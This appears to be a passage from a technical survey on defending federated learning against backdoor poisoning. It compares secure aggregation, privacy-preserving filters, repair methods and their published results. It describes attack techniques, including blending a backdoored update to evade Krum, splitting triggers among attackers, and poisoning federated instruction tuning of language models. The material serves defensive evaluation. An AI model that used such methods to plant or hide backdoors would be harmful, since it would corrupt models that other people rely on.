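An operator can rule out most of these methods by answering four questions in order: what information the server has access to, what clean data it holds, whether the model is still in training, and how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. The remaining methods need a trial run before use, because published results transfer poorly from one set-up to another.

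### What the server can see

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates. In a common design, pairs of clients agree on secret random numbers. One client of each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the sum. Follow a single weight for three clients, one of them malicious:

| Client | True value | Secret numbers | Value the server receives |
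|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | +7.1, +2.4 | 10.00 |
| B | 0.52 | −7.1, +5.3 | −1.28 |
| C, malicious | 0.80 | −2.4, −5.3 | −6.90 |
| Sum | 1.82 | 0 | 1.82 |

The server gets the correct average, 0.61, but cannot detect that C sent the unusual value. BayBFed, FLAME and FLTrust need the individual values that this protocol hides. *Armadillo* (2025) outlines a protocol in which each client shares secrets with only a few others, which makes it practical for large federations.

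If secure aggregation is switched off so that a filter can run, a curious server can reconstruct training examples from individual updates. Leaving it on does not give complete privacy either. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) cites work in which a malicious server inferred private information from the sum of the updates alone.

Some systems have no server, and each device averages the models of its neighbours. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single attacker among 16 devices raised the average backdoor success rate to over 60%. The paper's defence, ARGUS, has each device search the models it receives for a trigger, then compare its findings with those of the sender's other neighbours. A real trigger looks similar to all of them, while false alarms look random. ARGUS reduced the backdoor success rate from over 70% to below 7%. Without the comparison,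 devices with very different data rejected so many honest models that accuracy fell sharply.

### Filtering updates that the server cannot read

Cryptography can give a server some of the benefits of filtering without showing it the updates. In the simplest approach, each client proves that the size of its hidden update is within a set limit, and the server learns nothing else about the update. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that several earlier systems, including ELSA, ACORN and EIFFeL, enforce only simple limits of this kind.

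Limiting the size of updates works well against model replacement but poorly against slow poisoning. *BackFed* tested such a limit on CIFAR-10, without encryption. After a single attack with enlarged updates, the backdoor success rate was 0.0% with the limit and 99.4% with plain averaging. When the malicious clients attacked over 300 rounds without enlarging their updates, the rate was 48.9% with the limit and 58.2% with plain averaging.

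Filtering hidden updates is most practical with two or more servers that do not collude. With only one server, the clients have to exchange shares of their updates and do the private calculations themselves, which is hard for devices with limited resources. With two servers, each client splits every weight into two random-looking shares, for example 0.37 into 5.12 and −4.75, and sends one to each server. The servers can then jointly calculate distances between updates, but they have to exchange messages for each multiplication. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier private version of FLAME needed 14,840 seconds for one round with 32 clients and a ResNet-18 network. At that speed, 200 rounds would take 34 days.

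ABBR first compresses every update with the same random matrix, which each server can apply to its own shares without exchanging messages. The distances between updates stay roughly the same, but the number of multiplications per pair of clients now grows with the logarithm of the number of clients instead of the number of weights, which is in the millions. Because the distances are approximate, a few more malicious updates may pass, so ABBR also caps the size of the updates it accepts.

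Kasyap and colleagues use encryption that lets servers calculate on encrypted numbers. Each client multiplies its encrypted update by the same secret random factor. The servers calculate the filter's scores from these masked updates and decrypt only the results. If three distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 4.0 and the factor is 7, the servers decrypt 1.4, 2.1 and 28. The masking preserves the order of the distances, which is all Krum needs, but it also reveals their ratios. The system also runs FLTrust and MESAS. Updates stay private if at least one server is honest, and clients can check that the servers applied the filter correctly. The system ran up to ten times as fast as ELSA.

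An arrangement with less overhead suits filters like FLTrust. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), one server holds the masked updates and another holds the masks. Updates get more weight if they point in the same direction as a reference update, so the operator still needs a trustworthy reference.

If clients distrust the server, they may want public proof that it filtered honestly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) finds that Krum and the median take a lot of computation to prove for a full-sized model because they sort values, so it builds a filter from simpler steps. BayBFed would probably be even harder to adapt to this kind of proof, because its score needs exponentials and logarithms.

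### Clean data, stage of training and accuracy

A server with labelled clean data can use most kinds of repair, and one with only unlabelled clean data can still use distillation. A server with neither depends on its clients. The data are useful only if they are free of poison, cover every class and resemble the clients' data. An operator should also set some of the data aside to measure accuracy on images not used in the repair.

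While training continues, attackers can plant the backdoor again after every repair, so the server needs a filter as well. It should also save past global models and, if it can see individual clients' updates, a running sum of each client's updates, in case it later has to subtract an attacker's contribution.

The operator should set the acceptable loss of accuracy for each class before testing. With 43 equally common traffic signs, a model that stops recognising one of them loses only 2.3 points of overall accuracy.

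The table shows which kinds of defence remain possible. The losses are in percentage points on CIFAR-10. They come from different set-ups, so they show only rough sizes.

| Server sees | Clean data | Stage | Possible defences | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each update | None | Training | Multi-Krum, hidden honesty, BayBFed, FilterFL | 0 to 2 |
| Each update | Labelled | Training | FLTrust | About 2 |
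| Each update | Labelled | Training | A filter followed by fine-tuning | 5 to 10 |
| Only the sum | None | Training | Clients vote on each new model; proven size limits | Under 1 for size limits |
| Only the sum | None | Finished | Pruning guided by clients | Under 2 |
| Only the sum | Unlabelled | Finished | Distillation into a new network | 5 to 10 |
| Only the sum | Labelled | Finished | Trigger recovery, SCRUB-FL | 4 to 15 |
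| Each update, with stored sums and a known attacker | Unlabelled | Finished | Subtraction, then distillation | About 0 |

A server that sees each update can also use every defence listed for a server that sees only the sum. If the operator can accept losing only one point of accuracy, few repairs are suitable, and the operator has to rely on filtering from the start or retraining without the attackers.

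### What a good filter still lets in

Many filters assume that most clients in a round are honest. An honest majority in the whole federation does not guarantee this, because the server draws clients at random. With $N$ clients, $M$ of them malicious, and $n$ drawn per round, the probability of drawing exactly $k$ malicious clients is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{N-M}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}} .$$

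When ten clients are drawn from 100, of which 30 are malicious, the probability of drawing five malicious clients is 10.0%, six 3.1% and more than six 0.7%. Half or more of the drawn clients are therefore malicious in 13.8% of rounds, or about 28 rounds in 200, and a strict majority in 3.9%, as in the tests by Zafar and colleagues. The chance that none of the 200 rounds has a strict malicious majority is about 0.04%.

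| Malicious clients of 100 | Drawn per round | Half or more malicious | Strict majority malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.07% | 0.003% |
| 30 | 10 | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| 30 | 20 | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 22.1% | 10.2% |

Drawing more clients per round is an easy improvement if the server can handle the traffic. The operator does not know how many clients are malicious, so it makes sense to run the calculation for several possible numbers.

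Even a filter that works whichever clients are drawn in a round lets some malicious updates through. With three malicious updates per round on average, the server receives 600 in 200 rounds. A filter with a true positive rate of 97% admits 18 of them. It would need a rate above 99.8% to admit fewer than one on average.

Eighteen malicious updates may be enough to implant a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Lian and colleagues, a single malicious client raised the backdoor success rate to 51.5%, and it would have sent only about 20 updates in 200 rounds. When four malicious clients sent about 80 updates, FLAME admitted about 17 of them and Multi-Krum about four.

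### One filter, five different results

FLAME shows how little a single published score can tell an operator. These are its results on CIFAR-10 in five evaluations:

| Evaluation | Attack | Backdoor success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumari and colleagues | Enlarged updates trained to look normal | 0% | 91.9% |
| Lian and colleagues | 4 of 100 clients, 10 drawn per round | 27.7% | 81.5% |
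| Fenaux and colleagues | 2 of 20 clients, with knowledge of the honest updates | 55.6% | 82.2% |
| Wehbi and colleagues | 20 to 40 of 100 clients, 20 drawn per round | 67.94% | 57.0% |
| *BackFed* | 10 of 100 clients, 10 drawn per round | 84.2% | – |

In the *BackFed* run, FLAME rejected only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and 96% of the updates it rejected were honest. Plain averaging ended with a weaker backdoor, at 58.2%. FLAME may have strengthened the attack by rejecting honest updates that would have diluted it.

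Several differences might explain the spread:

- Kumari and colleagues tested enlarged updates. FLAME caps the size of updates, so this attack suits it. Lian and colleagues did not enlarge theirs.
- The share of attackers varied. In the tests by Wehbi and colleagues with 40 malicious clients, attackers made up at least half of the draw in about 22% of rounds, and FLAME keeps the largest cluster.
- The runs by Kumari and colleagues appear to have been short. The attack in *BackFed* lasted 300 rounds.
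- Lian, Wehbi and *BackFed* split the data with the same Dirichlet setting, $\alpha = 0.5$. Client data could therefore help to explain the gap between them and Kumari, but probably not the gaps among the three.
- Settings and code also differ. FLAME cost 25 points of accuracy in the tests by Wehbi and colleagues, which could mean that they added a lot of noise. Lian and colleagues had to repeat all their CIFAR-10 defence runs after finding that their code mishandled batch normalisation, a common component of image networks.

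None of the five evaluations changed these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. The dataset also matters. With the same attack design and filter, Lian and colleagues measured less than 2% on MNIST and FMNIST. Operators should therefore test a filter on data like their own, with the same number of clients per round as in their own system.

### Rehearsals without an attacker and with uneven data

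An operator does not know a real attacker's trigger, so it has to plant its own backdoor in a simulated federation, using public data or data from volunteers, and measure how often the backdoor works. Each test needs several runs with different random starts, because some attacks either succeed or fail completely, and an average hides this. If two defences are equally good, the chance that one of them would still win all five paired runs by luck is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 6.25%. With six runs, it is about 3%.

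The first test run should have no attacker and last as many rounds as the real training. The operator records accuracy for each class, the share of honest updates that the filter rejects, and whether it keeps rejecting the same clients. *BackFed* measures false alarms separately in rounds without malicious clients, and it measures accuracy by training a model from scratch with the defence switched on. Such a run would have shown that the mean rule of Zafar and colleagues can fail without any attack, as it did when it ruined a model on unevenly split FMNIST.

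The operator should then repeat the rehearsal with extremely non-IID data. The recent comparisons by Lian, Wehbi and Fenaux, and *BackFed*, used $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes the data only moderately uneven across clients. A test at $\alpha = 0.1$, or with one main class per client, is closer to a federation of specialised hospitals. The operator needs to run this test both with and without an attack, because a filter can fail by rejecting honest clients or by admitting malicious ones.

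### An attacker who knows the defence

Fenaux and colleagues give the attacker every advantage. Besides seeing the honest updates in advance, it knows the filter and its settings. Against Krum, the attacker mixes its ideal backdoored update $w_m$ with the average honest update $w_b$:

$$w' = \alpha\, w_m + (1-\alpha)\, w_b .$$

The attacker blends the backdoored update with the average honest one, and $\alpha$ is the backdoored update's share of the blend. The attacker simulates the filter and searches for the largest $\alpha$ that passes, halving the search range up to ten times. For example, if a weight is 0.80 in the backdoored update and 0.50 in the average honest one, and the filter accepts $\alpha$ up to 0.6, the attacker sends 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68. BayBFed's adaptive test did not search for such a limit.

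A single malicious client among 20 defeated Krum, and another defeated a size limit. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with eight malicious clients. Fine-tuning here means training the global model further on 2,000 clean labelled images (4% of the training data), with a limit on the size of each training step.

| Defence | Backdoor success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 84.6% |
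| FLAME | 98.3% | 80.1% |
| Krum | 100.0% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.7% | 82.2% |
| FLAME and fine-tuning | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum and fine-tuning | 26.9% | 76.0% |

Fenaux and colleagues explain why combining a filter with fine-tuning works. To survive fine-tuning, the attacker has to change the model a lot, which makes the attacker's update easier for the filter to detect. A small change gets past the filter, but fine-tuning can erase it.

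This is the best evidence so far for using a filter and a repair together, but the loss of accuracy is large. FLAME with fine-tuning was almost ten points less accurate than no defence, and its accuracy on non-IID data was 70.1%. Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as unbroken if the backdoor success rate stays below 50%. A third combination passed with a rate of 35.5%, which would be unacceptable for traffic signs. They argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the combination, but an attacker who also simulated the fine-tuning might do better.

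### Several triggers

A model can contain more than one backdoor, and attackers can divide one trigger among themselves. Lian and colleagues trained models on four separate pieces of a trigger. At the median, the most effective piece worked 86% as well as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. Models trained on the pieces have several partial backdoors, so a test that uses only the whole trigger could miss a piece that still works. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that use this attack as a test case, and none had measured the pieces separately.

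The position of the trigger pieces also affects how well repair works. With the pieces in the four corners of the image, the backdoor success rate after repair with Neural Cleanse was 58.4%, compared with 35.4% when every attacker used the complete trigger. Before repair, the two rates differed by only 7.1 percentage points. Kumari and colleagues tested BayBFed against clients that each planted up to four backdoors in the network traffic model, and the backdoor success rate stayed at zero. However, the attack weakened as the number of backdoors grew, so the test was easier than it appears.

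Testing should also include a trigger that the attacker optimises against the current global model. In *BackFed*, one such attack, IBA, reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 against all six detection methods. Its trigger already worked on up to 60% of images before any client had poisoned the model, because it exploited weaknesses that ordinarily trained models have. Rejecting malicious updates cannot remove those weaknesses, so the operator should compare the trigger's success rate on the defended model with its rate on an unattacked one.

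### Training on after a repair

A backdoor may return even if its success rate is low just after a repair. The rehearsal should therefore continue twice from that point, once with only honest clients to see whether the backdoor returns by itself, and once with the attackers still taking part to see how soon they can plant it again. For repairs that use generated samples, a further run without those samples would supply the control that SCRUB-FL's tests lack.

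There is little published evidence on this point. Of the 19 studies of coordinated backdoor attacks that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 report no honest rounds after the attack. *BackFed* continues training for 300 rounds after the attack and counts how long the backdoor success rate stays above 50%. With a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds with plain averaging but only six with the median. Measuring only at the end of the attack would have missed this difference, because the rates were then similar, at 58.2% and 59.5%. These runs followed attacks, not repairs. Wehbi and colleagues measured SCRUB-FL's models after the repair but did not report training them further.

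### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. *BackFed* also supports next-word prediction and sentiment classification of short texts, but all its models have fewer than 20 million parameters, while large language models have billions.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tests defences while clients train a language model to follow instructions. Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor success rate close to zero as long as most clients were clean. Both defences failed when many clients each held a few poisoned examples, because hardly any update was clean and none looked unusual. This can happen without any malicious clients, for example if many organisations download the same poisoned text from the internet.

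The evaluation does not include a Bayesian filter or a GAN-based repair. Extra computing power alone would not make the repairs work on text, because a generator learns by making small changes to its output, which is easy with the brightness of a pixel but not with a choice between two words. Protecting privacy also takes more resources as models grow. *When the Aggregator Cheats* notes that protocols which check the server's work remain resource-intensive for models with billions of parameters.
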